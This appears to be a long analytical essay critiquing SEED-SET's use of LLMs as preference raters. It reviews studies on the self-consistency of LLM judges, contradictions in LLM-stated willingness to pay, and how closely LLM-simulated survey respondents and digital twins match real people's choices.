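Neither study supports a claim that strong. Hoeijmakers and colleagues found that comparing pairs made most raters more consistent, but all six still contradicted themselves, and one did so more than before. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) didn't measure whether individual raters were consistent with themselves. In that study, 14 undergraduates with no experience of judging schoolchildren's writing assessed 183 short texts in which pupils explained to an alien what a school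 is.

Bouwer and colleagues measured how consistent the results were across raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Six raters who compared texts in pairs reached 0.82 with training and 0.79 without. Two raters who scored each text against five sample texts of known quality reached 0.91. Pairwise comparison was slightly less consistent in this study, even though it used three times as many raters.

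Both studies used only human raters, so they provide no direct evidence about LLMs, and any benefit they show from pairwise questions is a benefit for people. The developers claim on their project page that LLMs are free of self-inconsistency. If pairwise questions did eliminate it, they would do so for human raters too, and LLMs would have no advantage over people in this respect.

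## Whether LLM raters give the same answer twice

In MIT News, Parashar gave human inconsistency as a reason to use an LLM instead. That is a good reason only if LLMs are more consistent than people. An LLM may change its answer when a tester repeats a question exactly, or when only the wording or the order of the options changes. It may also give contradictory answers to two different questions.

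### The same question, word for word

LLMs are partly random by design. To produce each word of an answer, a model calculates the probability of every possible next word and then draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40% will answer "2" four times in ten. At a temperature of 0, it takes the most probable word, so it should always answer "1".

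Yagubyan ran his main experiment at a temperature of 1. For each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers 50 times. The average flip rate was 13.6%. It averaged 2.9% on 14 of the tasks, mostly factual questions and role-play, and 23.6% on the other 15, mostly coding, writing and reasoning. The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task.

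A tester can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, a single answer matched the majority of all 50 answers 87% of the time. Raising that to 95% took 11 answers on average, and for the hardest tasks even 50 weren't enough. At 11 answers per comparison, a SEED-SET run of 40 comparisons would need 440 answers. LLM raters have an advantage here because they can supply that many answers cheaply, and few people would agree to give so many.

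Yagubyan's flip rates are probably higher than a tester would see in the grid test. He chose pairs for their similar quality, and the raters scored them at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. He also randomized the order of the two answers, which may have caused some of the flips. The exact rule in the grid prompt is also less ambiguous.

Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models judge the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. In one test, the models compared pairs of chatbot conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the pairs. Its average flip rate was about 13% if two of the three runs agreed on each remaining pair, and higher if all three sometimes differed. The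 13% figure is close to Yagubyan's, although the model and the questions were different.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two sets of answers. On the conversations, the three models scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. They scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 on the simpler question of whether a summary contradicts its source article. All six scores are below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

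### Turning the randomness off

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes much of the variation. In Yagubyan's test, it cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%, though GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one task. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to how the provider runs the model, for example to tiny rounding differences when its computers process several requests together.

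Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) also found that an LLM rater's scores varied from run to run in *MÖVE*, a comparison of LLMs for the German public sector. They used GPT-4o mini as the rater, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, a number meant to make random draws repeatable. They note that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical answers even with these settings.

A temperature of 0 also hides how close a decision was, because a model that gives "1" a probability of 51% produces the same answer as one that gives it 99%. Repeated answers at a higher temperature would show the difference, which is useful in a preference test because it indicates where the rater only slightly favors one plan over another.

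A temperature of 0 also doesn't make the answers more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the models' verdicts on the summaries with human labels. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% at a temperature of 0, an average of 79.4% in a single run with randomness on, and 80.6% when they took the majority verdict of three random runs. The other two models followed the same pattern, and voting raised their scores by more than two points. These differences are small, but they suggest that a tester who can run a model several times should use the majority verdict rather than rely on a temperature of 0 alone.

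### A different order, wording or model

Boresta and colleagues found that the choices of the LLMs they tested depended largely on which option came first. Yagubyan reports a similar tendency in GPT-4o-mini, whose majority verdict favoured the answer he labelled as first on 21 of the 29 tasks. However, GPT-4o-mini had written all the answers with that label and GPT-4o had written the others, so GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own style rather than the first position. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the answers labelled as first on 17 tasks, which is within the range of chance.

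Testers can check whether order affects their results by showing the LLM every pair twice, with the plans swapped the second time. If the LLM picks whichever plan appears first both times, its answers reflect position and should not enter the preference model. This doubles the number of calls, but that is a small drawback compared with a distorted search.

Changes in wording are harder to deal with, because a question has no single correct wording. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning. One told the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. He tried both prompts on ten tasks with each rater, and the preferred answer changed in five of the 20 cases. Each verdict came from only 20 trials, so some of the closer ones may have changed by chance. Even so, wording may matter more in SEED-SET than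 in most uses of LLM raters, because the stakeholder exists only in the prompt. Two testers who describe the same utility commissioner in different words might get different preferences.

The choice of model can affect scores more than random variation between runs. Dalerci and colleagues had three models from different companies, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3, score the same 200 texts on measures such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. Scores differed two to four times as much between models as they did between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini. Agreement among the three models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. People don't agree much more than that on such tasks. Dalerci and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 0.4 to 0.7.

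Much of the disagreement came from the models' different standards for faithfulness. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the texts because it marked a text down for any point the source didn't state explicitly. Llama accepted points that a reader could reasonably infer. Both standards are defensible, and each model applied its own fairly consistently, so asking one model the same questions again would not have shown that the result depended on the choice of model.

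### SEED-SET's own robustness checks

Parashar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the LLM and its settings. Using the fire-rescue example, they measured the quality of the scenarios from the last ten rounds of the search. They scored quality with their own handwritten formula, which adds the damage from the chemical retardant to a factor for the risk of the fire spreading.

| What they varied | Average score | Spread |
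|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o, temperature 0, original prompt) | 5.23 | 0.56 |
| Temperature, in five steps from 0 to 1 | 5.40 | 0.58 |
| Prompt, with two vaguer versions | 5.26 | 0.57 |
| Model (GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini) | 5.37 | 0.56 |

The scores are almost the same, and Parashar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to changes in the rater. That is a fair conclusion about the search, but none of these checks compared the LLM's individual answers. If a new prompt reversed one answer in seven, the preference model would treat the reversed answers as noise, and the search could still find much the same neighbourhoods.

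The robustness checks show that the search can find good test cases despite inconsistent answers, not that the LLM answers consistently. That may be enough for someone who only wants good test cases, but the search should then also work with a similar amount of inconsistency from people. The checks therefore weaken one of the developers' reasons for preferring an LLM.

The fire-rescue example is also an easy case. The preferred scenarios are those with more chemical damage and more risk of spread, so the prompt's wording hardly matters when one scenario is higher on both. Parashar and colleagues had ChatGPT write the vaguer prompts, but high values on the same two measures are still preferred in these. The grid prompt would have been a harder test because it includes a threshold for coverage.

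A moderate effect could also have gone undetected. If the spread is the standard deviation across the five random starts, two five-run averages would have to differ by about 0.8, or 15% of the score, to be statistically distinguishable.

Yagubyan's results suggest that pairwise questions can make raters inconsistent with themselves, although Parashar and colleagues say such questions remove self-inconsistency. Yagubyan's raters also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the raters usually named a winner, and on many tasks the winner kept changing. A pairwise question turns even a tiny difference into a full vote for one answer. But separate scores were imprecise too, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way for a single score in his data.

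### Different questions about the same preference

A rater that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated can still give contradictory answers to related questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested for such contradictions by giving LLMs a short description of someone's preferences and asking what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

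Suppose a traveller wants a short trip but also cares about price. Flight A takes eight hours and costs $300, and flight B takes five hours and costs $360. The tester first asks the LLM about each flight without mentioning its price, and the LLM estimates that the traveller would pay up to $400 for A and $500 for B. The traveller would gain $100 by buying A and $140 by buying B, so B is the better deal by $40.

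The tester can also run a price check by asking the LLM directly how much B's price would have to change for the traveller to like both offers equally. To be consistent, the LLM should answer that B could cost $40 more. If it answers $90 more, its statements are $50 apart. If it answers that B would have to be $10 cheaper, its statements also conflict on which flight the traveller should buy.

In another check, the tester compares A and B through a third offer. Say flight M takes six and a half hours and costs $330. If the LLM rates M as $25 better than A, and B as $30 better than M, it should rate B as $55 better than A. If it rates B as only $40 better when comparing the two directly, it fails the check.

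Both checks assume that an offer's utility is the item's value to the person minus its price:

U(offer) = U(item) − price

Ford and colleagues put no other restriction on the utilities, so the traveller may value hours in the air in any way. But the assumption can fail for reasons other than inconsistency. For example, if a traveller has a fixed budget of $350, an extra dollar matters much more near that limit.

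The checks ran in July 2026 on six models, including three leading commercial ones. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, each time in a fresh request with no record of earlier answers. A model fails a check if its two estimates differ by more than random variation between calls would explain, so even a perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of checks by chance. A reversal means the two estimates clearly favour opposite offers.

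| Model | Price checks failed | Reversals in the 48 price checks | Step checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 6 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 1 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 4 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 5 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 2 | 40% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 1 | 6% |

Ford and colleagues also tested whether one utility function could explain all of a model's answers about one described person and one kind of purchase. Each model had nine such sets of answers. Five models failed the test on all nine sets and Qwen failed on four, so for every model the team rejected the hypothesis that one utility function could explain each set.

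A model whose answers vary a lot between calls can pass a check because its contradictions are hard to distinguish from noise, so the failure rates don't rank the models by consistency. This probably explains why Qwen failed the fewest price checks on flights, even though its answers about flights fitted a single utility function worse than any other model's. Claude Opus 4.8 failed more often, perhaps partly because its answers varied less.

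A failed check can also reflect only a small error. For the three commercial models, the typical error remaining after fitting the best utility function was 2 to 5% of the price for flights and about 2% for apartments. For hotels it was 19 to 20%, or more than $100 a night. The hotel questions included strange offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000, and people might not give coherent answers about those either. Reversals are more serious because they change what the person would buy. They occurred in 2 to 13% of the price checks.

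### Why asking again doesn't resolve a contradiction

Ford and colleagues divide each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + random error

Averaging repeated answers reduces the random error, which varies from call to call and averages zero, but not the persistent discrepancy, which comes from the question and is the same in every call. If the random error is typically $40 and the discrepancy is $50, averaging 16 answers reduces the random error to $10 and averaging 100 reduces it to $4, but the discrepancy stays at $50. It also becomes easier to detect, because there is less random error. Majority voting has the same limit, since it removes occasional errors but keeps errors the LLM makes every time.

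Small discrepancies can also accumulate. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues divided one change, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, into more and more steps and added up the LLM's answers. Claude Opus 4.8's total differed from its direct answer for the whole change by an average of 5.7% of the price with two steps and 17.1% with 16. For GPT-5.5, the difference grew from 5.8% to 11.6%. The test used only four such changes, so these figures are rough, but the difference was larger with 16 steps than with two for all six models.

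SEED-SET asks only for comparisons, answered with a "1" or a "2", so it never has to reconcile a comparison with a price. An LLM could also rank a set of plans consistently even if the dollar amounts it gives them don't add up. The results therefore don't show that SEED-SET's preference model is wrong about GPT-4o.

They matter more when the prompt is vague. One traveller in Ford's study would "pay somewhat more for a meaningfully shorter trip", without saying how much. SEED-SET's trial with four stakeholder groups also left the LLM to decide how much of one priority to trade for another. Ford's results suggest that these trade-offs depend on how the tester asks for them. An exact rule in the prompt avoids this problem in principle, but no utility function fits the rule in the grid prompt.

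### People and LLMs on the same task

Ford and colleagues did not test people, and they point out that what people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked. They suggest asking people and LLMs the same questions to find out which group contradicts itself more.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) compared people and LLMs on one task, reviewing papers submitted to the ICLR conference. It used about 28,000 human reviews and a similar number of reviews of the same papers from each of two LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. Every review rated a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

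A consistent reviewer should give similar overall scores to papers with the same three ratings. For each kind of reviewer, Kitch and Shah looked for the rule that best predicted the overall score from the ratings, allowing any rule under which a higher rating never lowers the overall score. The best rule's average squared error, which measures the variation in scores that no such rule can explain, was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for the human reviewers. The typical errors were therefore about 0.6, 1.1 and 1.1 points on the ten-point scale.

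The human figure combines the reviews of many people, so GPT-4o's apparent win may not mean that it is more consistent than an individual reviewer. Suppose one reviewer always gives papers with certain ratings a 5 and another always gives them a 7. The best single rule predicts a 6 and is wrong by one point each time, which gives a squared error of 1. That would account for most of the human figure, even though both reviewers were consistent. Nobody reviewed the same paper twice, so disagreement between people can't be separated from inconsistency within one person.

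GPT-4o's scores may also have been easier to predict because it used a narrower range of ratings than the human reviewers did. If its overall scores were bunched together too, any rule would have predicted them fairly well. Llama's result is more informative, because a single model's scores were almost as hard to explain as those of a whole community of reviewers who disagree about what makes a good paper.

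Many published comparisons of flip rates use different measures for LLMs and people. Yagubyan, for example, compares his LLM raters' self-consistency, meaning how often an LLM gave its own most common answer (86%), with how often two different people agreed with each other (81%). Two runs of the same LLM agree less than 86% of the time. His separate averages for stable and unstable tasks imply that two runs would disagree about 6% of the time on the stable tasks and 36% on the unstable ones, so they would agree roughly 80% of the time overall.

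That is close to the result in Clayton and colleagues' conjoint surveys, where people picked the same option again 77% of the time. But those people were choosing between immigrants or between housing developments, while the LLMs were judging essays and code. Yagubyan also chose closely matched pairs, whereas Clayton and colleagues used random ones. A fair comparison would give people and LLMs the same pairs, number of repeats and changes of order.

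An LLM at a temperature of 0 is probably more consistent than people when given exactly the same question twice. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate of 2.8% on close pairs is well below the 12 to 14% for people in the larger of Boerstler's kidney experiments, even allowing for the different questions. This evidence would have supported SEED-SET if it had claimed only that an LLM can be set up to repeat itself more reliably than most people.

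### Raters that are consistent and wrong

Consistency alone isn't a good enough reason to choose a rater. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the average scores of nine people. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

| Rater | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's scores | Average excess over people's scores |
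|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 10 points |

The more consistent model was further from the human scores on both measures. Disagreement among the people can't explain the gap, because the average correlation between any two of them was 0.97. Agreement that high is unusual for judgements of quality, perhaps because many of the answers were plainly bad. Newer and larger models would probably do better, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a rater such as GPT-5.5.

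A pairwise test would remove part of this error, since if a rater adds 23 points to every score, the difference between two answers stays the same. The low correlation would still be a problem. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.34 means that the rater and the people would agree on the better of two randomly chosen answers only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

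Asking a second model might not have exposed the problem, because the two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either model's did with the people's scores.

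## Whether LLM choices match those of the public

Tiwari tested small models, and had them grade answers rather than state preferences. Larger models are better at guessing what people want. The strongest result in their favour comes from economists who asked people and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, which of two lives they would rather have.

### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used 28 short life stories. In a published sample that wasn't used in the experiment, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied the income, year of birth and age at death (60 to 90) in each story, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. For each of six pairs of stories, respondents answered the question "Which life would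 you prefer for yourself?"

The team recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and invited them back about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The team weighted the answers to match the adult population in age, gender, race, education and income. The analysis covers 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. The team also gave GPT-5.4 the same questions and told it that it was an adult American. GPT-5.4 answered before the human results were published, so it can't have learned them in training.

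| Who answered the same question | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicts which life an American will choose better than another American does. GPT-4o, which did the rating in SEED-SET's grid test, also predicted better than a second person did, with a correlation of 0.28.

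### How a model can win by following the majority

A rater can match a person's choice more often than a second person does, without knowing anything about the person. Suppose 70% of people choose story A and 30% choose story B. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A agrees with 70% of people. It does better than a second person, who may be one of the 30%, even though it is wrong about everyone who chose B.

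Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of GPT-5.4's success this explains. They assume that people have a fixed preference in each pair but sometimes answer at random. They estimate that people answer at random 30% of the time, and that in an average pair 20% of people really prefer the less popular story. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and in 92% when it reasoned first, and guessed in the rest. These two figures are rough, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

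If the estimates are right, a rater that always gave the majority's answer would match about 71% of people's choices. GPT-5.4, at 66 to 68%, is already close to that limit. A rater that always gave each person's preferred answer would match about 85%, and would miss the rest only because people sometimes answer at random. To get from 71% to 85%, an LLM would need information about how individuals' preferences differ.

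To help GPT-5.4 match people's choices, the team told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another run, they added the person's answers to eight questions about topics such as money, risk and long life. Many of the LLM's choices changed, but their correlation with the human choices stayed between 0.33 and 0.36.

### What a longer life is worth

A preference test also has to measure how much of one thing people would give up for another. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth to people and to GPT-5.4, setting aside the randomly varied details. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuations rose one for one with people's and explained 84% of the variation in them, compared with 58% when it reasoned first.

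The results for single features were less close. Only two of the human valuations were precise enough for a useful comparison:

| Feature | GPT-5.4 answering directly | GPT-5.4 reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% above people's valuation | 126% above |
| Hardship at work | 32% below | 75% above |

Neither gap in the middle column is statistically significant, and the team concludes that GPT-5.4's direct answers are consistent with human valuations. But the margins of error are about 47 points for longer life and 34 for hardship, so the data are also consistent with a model that values a longer life nearly twice as much as people do.

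Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but apparently worse at valuing features. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on whatever stands out in a story, while trade-offs between income and years of life may depend more on intuition. People also slightly favoured the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4, when answering directly, favoured the second about five times as strongly. The analysis corrects for order effects, but a SEED-SET run would not unless the tester swapped the order of the plans.

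### Heating, travel and repairs

Studies on topics closer to a power grid are less encouraging, although most of them used older models. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a British survey about home heating in which 561 people chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump at various costs. They also answered questions about energy-saving renovation and who should own and control the equipment. Each topic had six questions with three options, and the LLMs had to predict the sixth answer.

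| What the prompt said about the person | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the age and size of their home | 47% | 37% |
| Plus income, education and similar facts | 47% | 39% |
| Plus attitudes to heating and the environment | 43% | 32% |
| Plus their five earlier choices | 77% | 50% |
| Plus all of these | 72% | 47% |

DeepSeek-R1 predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with 60% for a conventional statistical model of the survey and 33% for guessing. Respondents' earlier choices helped a lot, while facts about them and their attitudes helped little or not at all. The 77% doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek-R1 modeled how people weigh cost against emissions. If many respondents picked the heat pump every time, a rule that repeated each person's most common answer would also score well.

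The LLMs also chose the gas boiler and the option of no renovation too rarely. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar suspect that training pushes LLMs towards socially approved answers. Giving the LLMs earlier choices reduced the problem but didn't remove it. For DeepSeek-R1, a measure of the mismatch with the real distribution of answers fell from 275 to 15, still above the threshold of 6 for statistical significance. People may also overstate their green preferences in surveys, so the LLMs could be even further from what households actually buy. The paper also reviews a more favourable study, Fell (2024), in which an LLM repeated three energy surveys and its overall findings were close to the originals.

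SEED-SET's only check against human data uses records of trips between Sydney and Melbourne. A simulator generated profiles of people, and the LLM judged who was more likely to prefer flying. Parashar and colleagues then compared the profiles the LLM preferred with the real data on air travel. In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation.

| Variable | Real average | LLM-selected average | Real spread | LLM-selected spread |
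|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 | 49.9 | 19.6 |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 | 31.5 | 55.9 |
| Cost including time | 113.6 | 152.7 | 32.9 | 57.5 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The simulated averages for travel time and party size are close to the real ones, but average waiting time is 87% too high and average income is 52% too high. Parashar and colleagues attribute these errors to their simulator, which generates long waits too often and which they hadn't adjusted for the skewed distribution of real incomes. They don't explain why the spread is less than half the real figure for travel time and almost double it for costs.

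SEED-SET searches for cases that the rater will prefer, so the profiles would have similar travel times even if every judgement were correct. The narrow spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the LLM treats all air travellers as alike. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the LLM was right. The records include how each person travelled, so the team could have hidden some of those choices and counted how many the LLM predicted correctly.

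In *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures*, Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues (2025) surveyed simulated residents instead of a real community. They had GPT-3.5 invent 200 residents, each with 44 attributes such as age, occupation and disability, and asked these personas which water or power repairs should come first after a disaster. They then ranked nine repairs using the answers to 36 pairwise questions. No real residents took part, though the team plans to compare the method with real surveys.

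Their own checks give some reason for doubt. When they slightly reworded the prompt asking the personas to explain their choices, 11 of the 36 pairs of repairs changed order in the ranking. Across six versions of the prompt, restoring power to homes in the most vulnerable community ranked anywhere from first to eighth, though restoring water to that community's school always ranked in the top three.

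Telling the personas where they lived also didn't make them favour their own area. Those from the most vulnerable community favoured it in 41.6% of their choices when the prompt said they lived there, and in 42.8% when it didn't. Real residents might be more inclined to want power restored to their own area first.

In Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, LLMs voted on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers. They mostly favoured policies similar to those a conventional planning model recommended, but opposed taxes more strongly. The study had no real voters, so this difference could mean that the LLMs misrepresented the public's preferences or that they represented them more accurately than the planning model did.

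LLM answers can't be fixed with a standard correction because their errors don't all go in the same direction. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that LLMs choosing between travel options were generally willing to pay more than people are. By contrast, in a laptop study described in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), GPT-3.5 would pay only 64 to 90% of what people would for extra storage and memory.

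### Imitating particular people

Some researchers create a "digital twin" by giving an LLM much more information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. In the best-known project, Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each person's whole transcript into a prompt. The LLM then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, as that person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 when the prompt also included survey answers.

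These scores aren't the share of answers that the twins got right. The researchers divided that share by how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later:

normalized accuracy = share of the twin's answers that match the person's ÷ share of answers the person repeats

Dividing the twin's match rate by the person's own repeat rate allows for people changing their answers, as they did in the kidney studies. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85, even though it gets almost a third of the answers wrong.

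*Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a public dataset for building LLM digital twins of 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions. The last of its four survey waves repeated some experiments to measure how consistently people answered. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the basic twins' accuracy as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects found in people.

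Normalized accuracy is easy to misread because its scale doesn't run from 0 to 1. Suppose every question has two possible answers and people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again. A twin that guessed at random would match half of the answers and score 0.63. If people's changes are random slips, an 80% repeat rate means that each answer is wrong about 11% of the time, so a twin that knew the person's real views would match 89% and score 1.11.

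A model can also score high without knowing anything about the individual. In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4 matched 68% of people's choices when it knew only that they were American adults, and people matched their own choices 74% of the time. On the twins' scale, GPT-5.4 would score 0.91 and a randomly chosen stranger 0.82. A score near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of a good imitation, though the questions were different, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 would beat the twins.

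In Park's study, an LLM given only people's demographics scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey, and adding a two-hour interview raised the score by 0.09. In economic games, which are closer to a preference test than opinion questions are, the twins built from interviews scored only 0.66. *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of this research, reports that they had no advantage there over LLMs given only demographics.

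Another good check is whether digital twins, LLMs set up to answer as particular people, preserve the differences between those people on the same question. If one person is more willing to take risks than another, the first person's twin should also be more willing than the second's. Twins that all give the average answer can be fairly accurate and still fail this check. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers separately from accuracy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people do not make LLMs faithful to individuals.

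Twins may also do worse on unfamiliar subjects. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The life-story experiment shows that an LLM can answer questions nobody has polled, but it covered work, family and death, which people write about much more often than how much voltage fairness they would give up for resilience.

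### Too little variety

LLM respondents usually agree with one another more than people do. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared LLMs with Korean shoppers who had chosen instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The LLMs reproduced fairly well how preferences shifted between promotions, but they didn't reproduce how much the number of packets varied between shoppers or the unusually large and small purchases.

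Asking LLMs to act like a person can make their answers more alike. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 1,310 questions from psychological questionnaires. When the prompt told them to simulate a human, the variance between models' answers was about 61% lower than with a neutral prompt. This suggests that the models simulate a typical human in much the same way, though it doesn't measure variation between simulated people.

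Simulated differences between groups can be in the wrong direction as well as too small. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) made its predictions before the human answers came in. For three of the four group comparisons, the LLM largely predicted which questions would divide the groups and in which direction. But it missed some large differences. On a question about how long people kept their windows open, it predicted almost no difference between city and county residents (0.07 standard deviations), but city residents kept them open noticeably longer (0.41). It also predicted that Black respondents would keep them open for much less time than White respondents (−0.41), but they kept them open slightly longer (0.11). The paper suggests that access to air conditioning may explain the error.

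Pew Research Center notes that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. The wording of the task also affects the results. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) had LLMs vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When GPT-4o predicted how each person would vote, 66% supported more immigration. When it judged what would be best for each person, with most weight on the long term, support rose to 98%. A tester who asks which plan is better for rural customers, rather than which one they would choose, may therefore get the model's own opinion and far less disagreement than rural customers would express.

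A prompt that makes an LLM better at predicting individuals can make this problem worse. In the earlier example, 70% of people choose A. An LLM that always answers A matches 70% of people but makes the group look unanimous. An LLM that answers A for a random 70% of people gets the split right but matches only 58% of them. An LLM can do well on both individuals and the split only if it can predict which people prefer B. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompts that improve agreement with individuals can make the overall distribution less accurate.

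One response from researchers is fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here on real survey answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that this brings the predicted answers closer to each group's real distribution. It is only a partial solution. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a model trained on an earlier wave of the survey identified which questions people would disagree about most, but still understated how much they disagreed. Fine-tuning also needs a survey on a similar subject, which someone testing a new kind of grid plan may not have.

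Another approach is to give the LLM more than demographics. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that simulated respondents gave more varied answers about retirement when the prompt included a real person's survey answers. The question format may also partly explain why LLM answers vary too little. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) says that LLMs give too narrow a range when asked directly for a number, and proposes a different way to get ratings.

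A tester could also ask the LLM to describe a group's opinions instead of playing its members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research showing that LLMs describe the range of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. If so, asking what share of rural customers would prefer plan 1 should work better than having the LLM vote as 100 imaginary rural customers. The same paper cites a study in which an ordinary statistical model with no LLM matched the best LLM respondents.

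### Averages, groups and individuals

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) tested all three levels on the same data. The study used five LLMs to repeat six published conjoint surveys on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Each simulated respondent had the demographics of a real one and saw the same options.

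All five models passed the easiest test, which measured how often the chosen options had each feature, but passing it means little. If half the candidates in a survey are women and people pick the woman 52% of the time, choosing by coin toss would be only two points off. The models also usually got the direction of each feature's effect right, but not its size. Their average error was often more than five percentage points, which is as large as a typical effect in surveys of this kind. Results for subgroups were worse and less stable.

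No model passed the test for individuals, which required a score of 0.7 on a measure similar to accuracy. That score was possible in principle, because at the 13% error rate that Clayton and colleagues found in conjoint surveys, a rater that predicted everyone's real preferences perfectly would match about 87% of their answers. Hung and colleagues chose cheap models, and more capable ones might score higher. But the original surveys were already public, so their results may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised the scores.

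The level that matters for SEED-SET depends on the stakeholder. The prompt in the main grid test states the rule, so the LLM needs no knowledge of the public. When the prompt only names a stakeholder, the LLM has to supply the preferences itself.

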